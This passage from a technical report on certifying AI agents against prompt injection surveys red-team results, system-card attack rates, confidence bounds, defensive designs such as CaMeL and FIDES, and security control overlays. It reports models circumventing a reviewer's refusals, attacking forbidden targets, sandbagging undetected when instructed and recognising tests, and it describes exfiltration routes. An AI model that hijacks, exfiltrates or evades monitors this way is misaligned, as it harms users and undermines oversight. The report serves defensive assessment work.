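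This condition makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, which gives the 8.5%. For the office assistant, a certifier should usually count the 16%, because money paid to a thief is gone even if the assistant tells the clerk about it. Concealment matters more for slow attacks, such as a false note in memory, because someone who notices in time can undo the damage.

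The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. They saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, and the organisers asked for the vendors' filters to be turned off. It was also harder in one way, because an attacker could send only one message per run and couldn't follow up on the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-message attack. Buyers may want to know that several of the developers whose models took part helped design the scenarios, although not all of those models did well.

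The organisers also tried successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry. An assessor who collects attacks on a cheap open model and then tries them on a strong commercial one should expect them to fail, and should treat that failure as only weak evidence that the commercial model is secure.

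### Rates in system cards

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. These figures have improved quickly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. By then, OpenAI had stopped using two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them.

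The same card also includes a less favorable result from an outside tester, Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 attacks from its competitions on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's 0.21% applied to each of 15 independent attempts, the attacker would succeed about 3% of the time. The two companies' figures don't contradict each other, because the attacks differ, but they would give a buyer quite different impressions of the model's security.

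A certifier should give more weight to the outside figure, because OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and to test it internally. A model may learn to resist one attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to another's. OpenAI also tested whether users could talk the model out of its rules, and an attacker it had kept out of training wrote half of the fixed prompts for those tests. A certifier can ask for the same in injection tests.

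Anthropic's cards show similar progress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, adaptive attacks on the model in coding work had a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Before using a figure like this, a certifier has to establish whether it is a percentage of scenarios or of attempts. If attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in only 0.41% of scenarios, the model is very hard to hijack, but if 0.41% of attempts succeeded and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would get through 56% of the time.

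### What the counts can support

The retry formula from the discussion of attackers turns a success rate of 1% into a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but published results can depart far from it. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 85% within ten attempts, and success within 200 would have been practically certain. When CAISI repeated attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate also rose less than the formula would give, from 57% to 80%.

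The likely reason is that an average combines scenarios where the attack almost always works with others where it hardly ever does, and retrying changes little in either. The certifier should therefore report each outcome separately. The tasks in CAISI's set ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and very damaging, which the 57% average did not show. The setting mattered just as much with Opus 4.6, since all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

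If no attack succeeds in testing, the tester can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the office assistant withstands all 5,000 trial attacks. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^5000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/5000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.06%. In general, the 95% bound after *n* trials with no successful attack is about 3/*n*.

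An upper bound of 0.06% allows up to 60 hijacks for every 100,000 hostile messages the assistant reads. To lower the bound to one hijack per 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials with no successful attacks, which is more than all the attempts in the second Gray Swan competition. A single successful attack in the original 5,000 trials would raise the bound to roughly 0.095%.

The bound also assumes 5,000 independent trials. If the tester wrote 50 hostile emails and made 100 slight rewordings of each, rewordings of the same email will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test amounts to only 50 trials, and the bound rises to 6%.

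Neither calculation holds against an attacker who learns, because both treat every attempt as a random draw from the tester's collection. After a success, a real attacker can send the same message again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had once beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time on the same model. An attacker who has found such a message has about an even chance of success each time they send it, even if the assistant passed all 5,000 trials. The 0.06% remains a fair estimate for the many attackers who will send stock messages like those in the test.

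### Testing for overreach

To test for overreach, testers have to create situations that encourage it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes several ways of doing this, all without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products.

In Codex, a second model reviews certain risky commands and can block them, with a message telling the agent not to try anything similar. The agent should then stop or find a safer way. One test starts just after such a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, and exploited a gap in the reviewing system in 0.3%, while Astra never tried to get around it. In a related test, the obstacle was part of the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have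 been trained on them.

Another test used security exercises so hard that the agent would probably fail. The agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers put a second hidden text in the equipment running the exercise, where it was easier to reach but off limits. Sol seriously attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks. The rule of three also applies here, since no violations in 300 runs would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 1%.

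OpenAI ran the tests most similar to the office assistant's work in simulated email, messaging and sales software. The instructions were vague and the permissions confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish. The company tested agents with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
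|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model's payments and hardly any to the newer model's handling of data. Because the policy consists only of written instructions, a company that rewrites its system prompt could lose the benefit without noticing. The rates show that the problem has not gone away, but OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the office assistant won't necessarily make an unauthorized payment one time in 23.

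OpenAI also simulated ordinary use with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's work in Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed. A company could run a similar test by giving the assistant a copy of last month's mail and having someone compare each action with the assistant's written limits. This finds mistakes the assistant makes in normal work, but a month of mail may include nothing that would lead it to exceed those limits, so the tester needs the artificial obstacles as well.

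### When the model suspects a test

All these results are less reliable if the model recognises the test, and evidence is growing that models do. During automated audits, Anthropic examines its models' internal activity and scores from 1 to 10 how much a model's belief that it is being tested affects what it does. A score of 6 or more means that the belief is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

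The model did not necessarily behave better than usual in 43% of the audits. The blogger complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

If a model suspects that it is in a hijacking test, the measured attack success rate could be too low or too high. The model may look harder for planted instructions and refuse one that it would have followed in real use, which lowers the rate. Or it may treat the test as a game without consequences, as Anthropic's models did when they attacked real companies during security exercises, which raises the rate.

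Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but the absence of such remarks is poor evidence that the model did not suspect a test. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When instructed to do badly on a test on purpose, Astra could do so without the monitors catching it, though nobody has shown that it does this uninstructed.

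A better check is to run the same attacks on the office assistant twice, once in an obviously artificial mailbox with names like "Test User" and once in a copy of the company's real mailbox. If 2% of attacks succeed in the first and 6% in the second, the certificate should report 6%, and the gap is a rough measure of how much the setting matters. If the rates are about equal, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have behaved the same in both or may have recognised both as tests.

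### Choosing a pass mark

The simplest pass mark is a fixed rate, such as allowing no more than 1% of attempts from a named collection of attacks to succeed. It is easy to check, testers can repeat the test after every update, and buyers can compare suppliers. It is also the easiest pass mark to meet without being secure. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, so it would have passed a 5% limit, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Suppliers can train on a published collection, and even a secret one becomes outdated. A standard that sets a rate would at least have to specify the number of attempts, the rate's denominator, and a minimum for benign utility. The average success rate in the first Gray Swan competition could pass or fail a 5% limit depending on whether successes are divided by attempts or by sessions.

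A certifier could instead set how much effort the attackers can make. Five experienced attackers might get two weeks, full documentation of the defences and an automated attack tool, and the assistant would pass if none of them obtained a payment or a confidential file. This tests the assistant against attackers who can adapt to its defences, and lets buyers compare them with the attackers they expect. All 13 models in the second competition would have failed a rule that allowed no successful attacks of any kind. A rule that covered only particular outcomes would be easier to meet, since nobody hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

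Effort is hard to standardise, however. A small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced that competition's results, so two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant because one had hired more skilled attackers. Attack tools are also improving, so two weeks of work may achieve more in 2027 than in 2026. The certificate would need to state when the test took place, how experienced the attackers were and how much computing power they used.

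The third possibility is a limit on harm, such as a guarantee that a hijacked assistant can lose the company no more than 2,000 euros a day. The certifier assumes that the hijack succeeds and checks whether the payment server enforces the limit, so the result doesn't depend on how an email is worded or whether the model detects the attack. Without a daily limit, the 60 hijacks that 5,000 clean trials cannot rule out could cost 30,000 euros at 500 euros each, and more if each hijack leads to several payments. But a limit works only for harm that somebody can count and cap. A leaked contract has no agreed price, and neither does a message telling every customer to pay into a new account. An assistant that lost 50 euros to thieves every day would also pass, even though no company would want it.

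For the office assistant, a limit on harm is the best basis for certifying payments, because software outside the model can enforce it. Leaks and false messages to customers need the fixed-effort test, since the assistant must be able to write to strangers. A fixed rate is most useful as a quick check after each update, and a sudden rise in the attack success rate is a good reason to bring the attackers back. If the attackers get a contract out within their two weeks, the company should change what the assistant can read or send before repeating the test. If it instead trains the model to refuse that one message, passing a second team's test might only mean that the second team was less skilled.

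## Checking that the design limits the damage

No model in the two public competitions resisted every attack, so an assessor should follow David C's advice to assume the worst and ask what a hijacked office assistant could still do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a design rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

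A common objection is that an agent under this rule gets much less done. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that strict designs lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, though they consider the comparison behind this figure unfair. Much of the loss comes from tasks in which the agent's next step must depend on what a stranger wrote.

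### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them has no private data to leak, never reads the attacker's text, or can't send anything to the attacker. The office assistant has all three, since it reads the company's files, opens strangers' email and writes to outside addresses. The third capability is easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can request a web address, even just to load an image. EchoLeak used an image request to get data out of an assistant that couldn't send email.

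The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover an assistant that holds no secrets but can pay invoices. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta wants agents to have at most two of these in a session. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

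Meta shows three ways to fix an email assistant that breaks the rule. Each would cost the office assistant something different.

| What the company restricts | What the office assistant loses |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input: it reads mail only from trusted senders | Mail from new customers and suppliers |
| Sensitive access: it has no contracts and no bank login | Paying invoices, and any answer that needs the company's files |
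| Outside effects: it writes only to trusted recipients, or after approval | Answering strangers and paying suppliers unattended |

The third restriction fits the job best. Read strictly, it requires an employee to approve every payment, including those under 500 euros that the assistant now makes alone. The company has a good argument for keeping small payments automatic if the payment server accepts only accounts on the supplier list and amounts that match an approved order. The server would then check each payment against data the attacker can't change, which arguably counts as the other means of validation that Meta allows.

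Outgoing mail has no such check. Limiting it to known contacts would stop the assistant from emailing the contracts to a stranger, but the company's own customers are known contacts, and a hijacked assistant could still tell them to pay into a new account. Mail to customers therefore needs approval too, or a fixed set of templates that can't include bank details.

The company could also divide the work between two sessions, because Meta counts properties per session. One would answer strangers using public information, and the other would search contracts on employees' behalf, with no way to send anything out. The assistant's notes could defeat this separation, because a note about a contract would bring private data into the session that writes to strangers. *SPA* (2026) describes a design for agents with memory in which stored items keep their security labels from one request to the next.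 An assessor can test the separation by putting an unusual made-up phrase in a contract, having an employee ask about that contract, and then trying to get the phrase out by email.

An agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm. Meta says the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and warns that a user may confirm a request without checking it.

### Six design patterns

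Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that an injection can do little damage, none of which involves recognising the attack.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests the developers did not foresee | Nothing through the data, which the model never reads |
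| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Tasks in which one result decides the next step | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide by document | Get the wrong answer for their own document |
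| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the model with tools handles the results by name, without seeing them | Plans that depend on what the text says | Tamper with any text the first model drafts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before anything untrusted arrives, and other software runs it | Steps the program did not provide for | Change the values that the program passes along |
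| Context minimization | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on how the user put the request | Inject through retrieved data, unless another pattern prevents it |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness under the planning patterns, because the choice and order of its actions should hardly ever depend on an outsider's text. This holds for paying invoices, where the steps are the same every time. It is less convincing for answering a stranger's question, since the question determines which files the assistant has to look up. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that require acting on untrusted content as the deepest open problem for such designs. Developers currently handle these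 tasks by asking the user for approval, which brings back the problem of tired people clicking "allow".

Approval can fail even when the approver is alert. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an email with a hidden injection makes the assistant look up further sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The employee sees an ordinary reply and approves it. The company's mail server could strip such characters, and an assessor can test this by sending a message that contains them.

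### How CaMeL works

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is the best-known design that combines the dual-LLM and code patterns. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that it repairs a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier. Suppose a user asks a dual-LLM agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, but an injection in them can make the model that reads them return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan was correct.

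If a clerk asked a CaMeL version of the office assistant to pay this morning's invoice from the paper supplier, it would work like this.

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the list of tools, but no email or file. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
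3. When the program needs a value from the invoice, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in the form the program asked for.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the invoice also has the invoice as a source.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their records, and return "allow" or "deny". A payment policy might accept an account number only if it comes from the supplier list, and otherwise have the clerk decide.

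CaMeL calls the records in the fourth step capabilities, though they are labels on data and not keys of Hardy's kind.

If the invoice contains an instruction to mail out the contracts, the second model may follow it, but that model has no mail tool and the program has no line that sends contracts. CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads, however it is worded, can't add a tool call to the plan and can supply a call's arguments only where a policy permits it. This guarantee holds only if the clerk's request is genuine, the tool servers are trustworthy, the policies are right and the interpreter has no faults, so an assessor has to check each of these.

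*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two faults in CaMeL's interpreter. First, the interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable alone. If a program sets a marker to "no" only when the bank balance is low, an unchanged marker reveals that the balance is not low, yet the marker is still labelled "public". Second, CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks data. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether a policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. An attacker would need the planning model to write a program that leaks in one of these ways, so these leaks are probably a smaller worry for the office assistant than a false invoice. But they show that an assessor can't assume the interpreter is sound because the idea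 behind it is. CaMeL's developers have not proved its tracking correct, and they described two further leaks of this type themselves.

### What CaMeL does not prevent

An attacker can still lie to the assistant. If a supplier on the list sends an inflated invoice, CaMeL will correctly record where the amount came from, and a policy that checks only the account number will allow the payment. A hostile document can also lead to a misleading summary, which is explicitly outside CaMeL's scope. The design does not protect the finance manager who approves a large payment based on such a summary.

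Users can also give an attacker control through their own instructions. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues note that this attack succeeded both in CaMeL's original evaluation and against their own design. In another task, the user tells the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tools the file named, which let the attack succeed when the policies were off. An employee who tells the office assistant to "deal with the new mail" makes much the same request.

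Tool poisoning is out of scope as well. Kolluri and colleagues explain that CaMeL and similar designs trust tool descriptions, so one of the office assistant's three tool servers could still influence the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the design for trusting the user's first prompt, which may contain text that an employee pasted from an outsider's email.

### How much work gets done

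Narisetty and colleagues report the original result, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Others who ran CaMeL in 2026 completed a much smaller share of tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version resisted all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with two models on the banking tasks. Completion rates were 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policies off, and 37.5% for both models with the policies on. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the policies on. The percentages are rough because there are only 16 banking tasks, and both papers promote a competing design. Still, a supplier who quotes the 77% should have to measure completion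 again on the buyer's tasks, with the buyer's policies on.

An attack success rate of zero is little evidence of how a safeguard works. AgentDojo includes a simple defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs in advance and the harness disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that none of 576 attacks on banking tasks succeeded against it, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Without any defence, only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded. An assessor should also check how many of the test attacks could have worked. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack that Garby and colleagues used, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so a plan written in advance would normally defeat it without any policy. The other 47 are a better test of whether the policies work.

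Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, object to how researchers usually measure the drawbacks of strict controls. Studies compare a strictly controlled agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that may do anything, as if somebody had approved all of its actions. In practice, many companies have a person approve every consequential action. Tracking where data came from lets an agent do more on its own than it could under that arrangement. The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model were as follows.

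| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| The same agent with data tracking, asking only when a policy fails | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planning model about the policies | 59.1% | About 17 |

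The experiment assumed that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. Real employees do worse, which is a reason to ask them less often. Judging by the figures, data tracking would save work at a company whose employees already approve each of the assistant's emails. A company that lets the assistant send mail freely would mainly notice the blocked tasks.

### Data tracking in products

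Microsoft's FIDES is less rigid than CaMeL. Its planning model picks one step at a time and can read untrusted text, but once it has read any, the software blocks consequential actions unless a person approves them. In Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, the user can instead endorse the text. If a harmless email lists ten small jobs, the user can read the email and endorse it once rather than approve ten separate actions.

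This approach has moved beyond research prototypes. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through tool calls. In another post, Microsoft describes prototypes for its GitHub Copilot command-line agent and for MCP. A supplier that builds on Agent Framework has this protection only if somebody turns it on and labels the sources. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats content as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. To test for this, an assessor can connect a new mail folder without labelling it and see whether a message there can trigger a payment.

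Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write every branch of a task before seeing the screen. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new actions but could steer the agent between planned ones. For example, if the plan said to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that looked like one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The office assistant avoids this problem because it uses separate tools for mail, files and payments. If it switches to screen control, a certifier should treat it as a different product.

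Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that it tracks data correctly, and tested it with three models on the banking tasks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the task that tells the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file. The proof covers only what the interpreter tracks. The planning model can declare in advance that a program may use certain untrusted data, and both attacks relied on such an exception. With the exceptions disabled, the attack failed, but one of the models completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 75%. An assessor should ask for the list of exceptions first, because an attacker would try to exploit them.

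Hardly anyone has attacked these designs as persistently as Nasr and colleagues attacked filters and trained models. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. They work for a security company that builds its own tools on this approach. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to fool the model that sets the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. They treat the result as preliminary because they used a small model and a single type of adaptive attack. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to 27%. An assessor with two weeks of red-team time should spend some of it on the policies and labels, even when the supplier says the design is immune to injection.

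### Sandboxes, limits and filters

Most agents on sale have no data tracking, and their suppliers rely on more familiar safeguards. Some of these safeguards give guarantees, but usually narrower ones than suppliers suggest in their sales material.

If its isolation software works, a sandbox protects every file and network outside it, but it does not control how the agent uses the tools it is allowed to use. The office assistant's mail and payment tools run on their own servers, so a sandbox around the harness would not have stopped the email with the contracts. Sophos, a security company, notes that OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the user enables it, and that OpenClaw's own documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". The assessor should ask for the settings of the installed copy, then try from inside the sandbox to open a forbidden file, reach an unlisted server and change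 the sandbox's settings.

An outbound allow-list names the network addresses an agent may contact. It can restrict traffic to those addresses, but it can't guarantee that an attacker won't get the data. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, and ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* reports that Anthropic has also had data leave through approved domains. For each address on the list, the supplier should be able to say whether an outsider could read something the agent sends there. An outsider could do so through a file-sharing site or a service that fetches other pages, even if a reputable company runs it. The assessor can then place a dummy contract in the files and try to extract it through every listed address. If the chat window loads images, it needs the same test.

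A spending cap gives the firmest guarantee if the bank or payment server enforces it and the assistant has no permission to raise it. If the cap is only written into the system prompt, the model may not follow it. Besides trying one payment above the cap, the assessor should send twenty payments at once that together exceed it, because a server that checks the running total before recording each payment may let all of them through. They should also send payments just before and just after midnight, since a daily cap of 2,000 euros may allow 4,000 within two minutes. If the assistant can pay from two accounts, the cap has to cover both.

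The company can make some actions reversible by delaying them or keeping a copy. It could hold payments to new suppliers for a day, keep outgoing mail in a queue for ten minutes, and move deleted files to a folder that the assistant can't empty. The assessor can ask for a drill in which the assistant deletes a hundred files and an employee restores them, and record how long this takes and what is missing afterwards. A successful drill proves that the company can undo the action within a certain time, but the assessor can only estimate how likely it is that someone will notice in time. Ten minutes is unlikely to be enough at two in the morning, when the assistant sorts the mailbox. Backups would have helped after the Replit deletion, but the company can't undo the disclosure of a contract once a stranger has read it.

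Filters that flag injections make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that they make attacks harder, since an injection has to get past both the filter and the agent, but the filter is often a language model and can itself be compromised by an injection. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. An assessor should ask how the filter performed against attackers who knew about it, how much legitimate mail it blocks, and what happens to flagged messages. If the harness deletes them silently, the company may lose a real invoice or never learn of an attempted attack. If it sends them to an employee, the filter also works as an alarm, which can be useful even if it misses some attacks. But for any outcome the company has called unacceptable, the assessor should turn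 the filter off and check that something else still prevents it.

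## Extending existing security standards to agents

Tests and design checks produce evidence about the office assistant, but a certifier also needs a published standard to compare that evidence with. Auditors already use several, but these were written mostly for ordinary software, so some requirements fit agents better than others. Some need only a few more words to cover agents, while at least one calls for a check that nobody can make on ordinary text.

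### How an overlay works

Many security teams choose their controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), a catalogue of 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk. NIST issues no certificates against it, so a certifier using it must decide which controls apply and what counts as meeting them.

A control consists of a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. The penetration testing control, CA-8, requires an organisation to have testers try to break into its systems, but lets it choose which systems to test and how often. A company that tests its public website every five years meets this requirement as worded, even if it has never tested how its AI assistant handles a hostile email.

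An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that people writing an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the controls leave blank. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, already does something similar. Its *Access Control* document lists controls with FedRAMP's own guidance and values, or with a note that there are none.

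*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes NIST's method for writing overlays. Overlay writers choose a use case, assess its risks, select and tailor controls for those risks, and compare them with the controls the organisation already has. Pillitteri and Vassilev give the example of an attacker who corrupts a model, and list 11 controls that might help. Any interested group may write an overlay, so a certifier of AI office assistants could publish one without waiting for NIST.

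### Eight controls for the office assistant

| Control | What it demands now | Why an agent strains it | Possible wording (author's illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4 Information flow enforcement | The system enforces approved rules on where information may travel | The model mixes contracts and strangers' mail in one prompt, and its output carries no label | Give the model's output the strictest label of anything in its prompt, and block messages that break the flow rules |
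| AC-6 Least privilege | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | Nobody can list beforehand what a request in a chat window will need | Issue permissions for each task, never beyond the rights of the person asking |
| IA-9 Service identification and authentication | Chosen services prove their identity before communication starts | A genuine tool server can still send hostile instructions | Record each tool's description at approval, and disconnect the tool if it changes |
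| AU-10 Non-repudiation | Irrefutable evidence ties chosen actions to a person, or to a process acting for that person | The evidence shows what the assistant did, not whether the clerk wanted it | For each payment and outside message, record who asked, which agent acted and every source of text in the prompt |
| SI-10 Information input validation | The system checks that chosen inputs are valid | Any text is a valid email | Check every tool call against data that outsiders cannot change, and treat free text as untrusted even after a filter has passed it |
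| CM-3 Configuration change control | The organisation decides which kinds of change to control, then reviews, approves and records them | A model provider or tool server can change the agent's behaviour from outside | Control changes to the model, system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and approval rules, and repeat the hijacking test before accepting one |
| CA-8 Penetration testing | Testers attack chosen systems at a chosen frequency | The result depends on how well the testers word their attacks and how often they try | Twice a year, and after any change of model, give skilled testers two weeks and full documentation, and report attempts and successes for each outcome |
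| SR-3 Supply chain controls and processes | The organisation has a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in its supply chain | An agent may load new tools or packages long after the purchasing review | Allow only listed model providers, tool servers and packages, and prevent the agent from changing the list |

The existing text often suits agents better than its age would suggest. One optional addition to AC-4 has software compare a label on the information with a label on its destination. In NIST's example, a Top Secret item may not flow to a place marked Secret. Microsoft's FIDES applies much the same idea to email and tool calls. An assessor could therefore accept data tracking as a way to meet this control, which security staff have known for years.

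AC-4 is hard to apply to text written by a model. A file server passes on a labelled file unchanged, but a model may read twenty passages and write new text, and nobody can reliably tell which passage shaped which sentence. The wording in the table therefore gives the output the strictest label of anything in the prompt. This is safe but restrictive, because one confidential contract in the prompt would block a harmless reply about opening hours.

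AC-6 already covers processes acting on behalf of users, which includes agents. One of its enhancements describes the confused deputy: it stops chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person who starts it, who could otherwise gain those privileges indirectly. Tymshare's compiler broke this rule. The office assistant can follow the rule and still leak the contracts, because the clerk starts it, not the attacker.

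Evidence collected for AU-10 can be sound but misleading, as with the audit trail for invoice 2217. If the trail recorded the source of each piece of text in the prompt, but not the text itself, an investigator could see that the prompt included a stranger's email.

CA-8 needs less work than its blanks would lead one to expect. In NIST's discussion of the control, testers start with full knowledge of the system and measure how well it resists attackers with limited time, resources and skill. This is close to the fixed-effort test described earlier. But the skills listed are in network, operating system and application security, and a tester who has all of them may still be poor at writing an email that a model will obey. An overlay should require evidence that the testers have hijacked agents before.

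An addition to CM-3 that would suit the assistant well has software respond automatically to unauthorized configuration changes, for example by halting selected functions. The harness could turn off the payment tool as soon as any tool's description changed. The assistant's own notes are harder to cover, because it may write several a day and no committee will review each one. An overlay could treat notes as untrusted data and apply change control only to files that the harness loads as instructions.

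### Input validation without a grammar

Software can validate an input if somebody has defined what a valid one looks like. A program can check that a payment amount is positive and that an account number has the right length and check digits, and reject anything else. No such definition separates harmful emails from harmless ones, because the same words can be either, depending on who wrote them. "Please send the current contracts to our accountant" is an ordinary request from a long-standing supplier, an attack if a thief wrote it, and an instruction the assistant should follow if the clerk typed it into the chat window.

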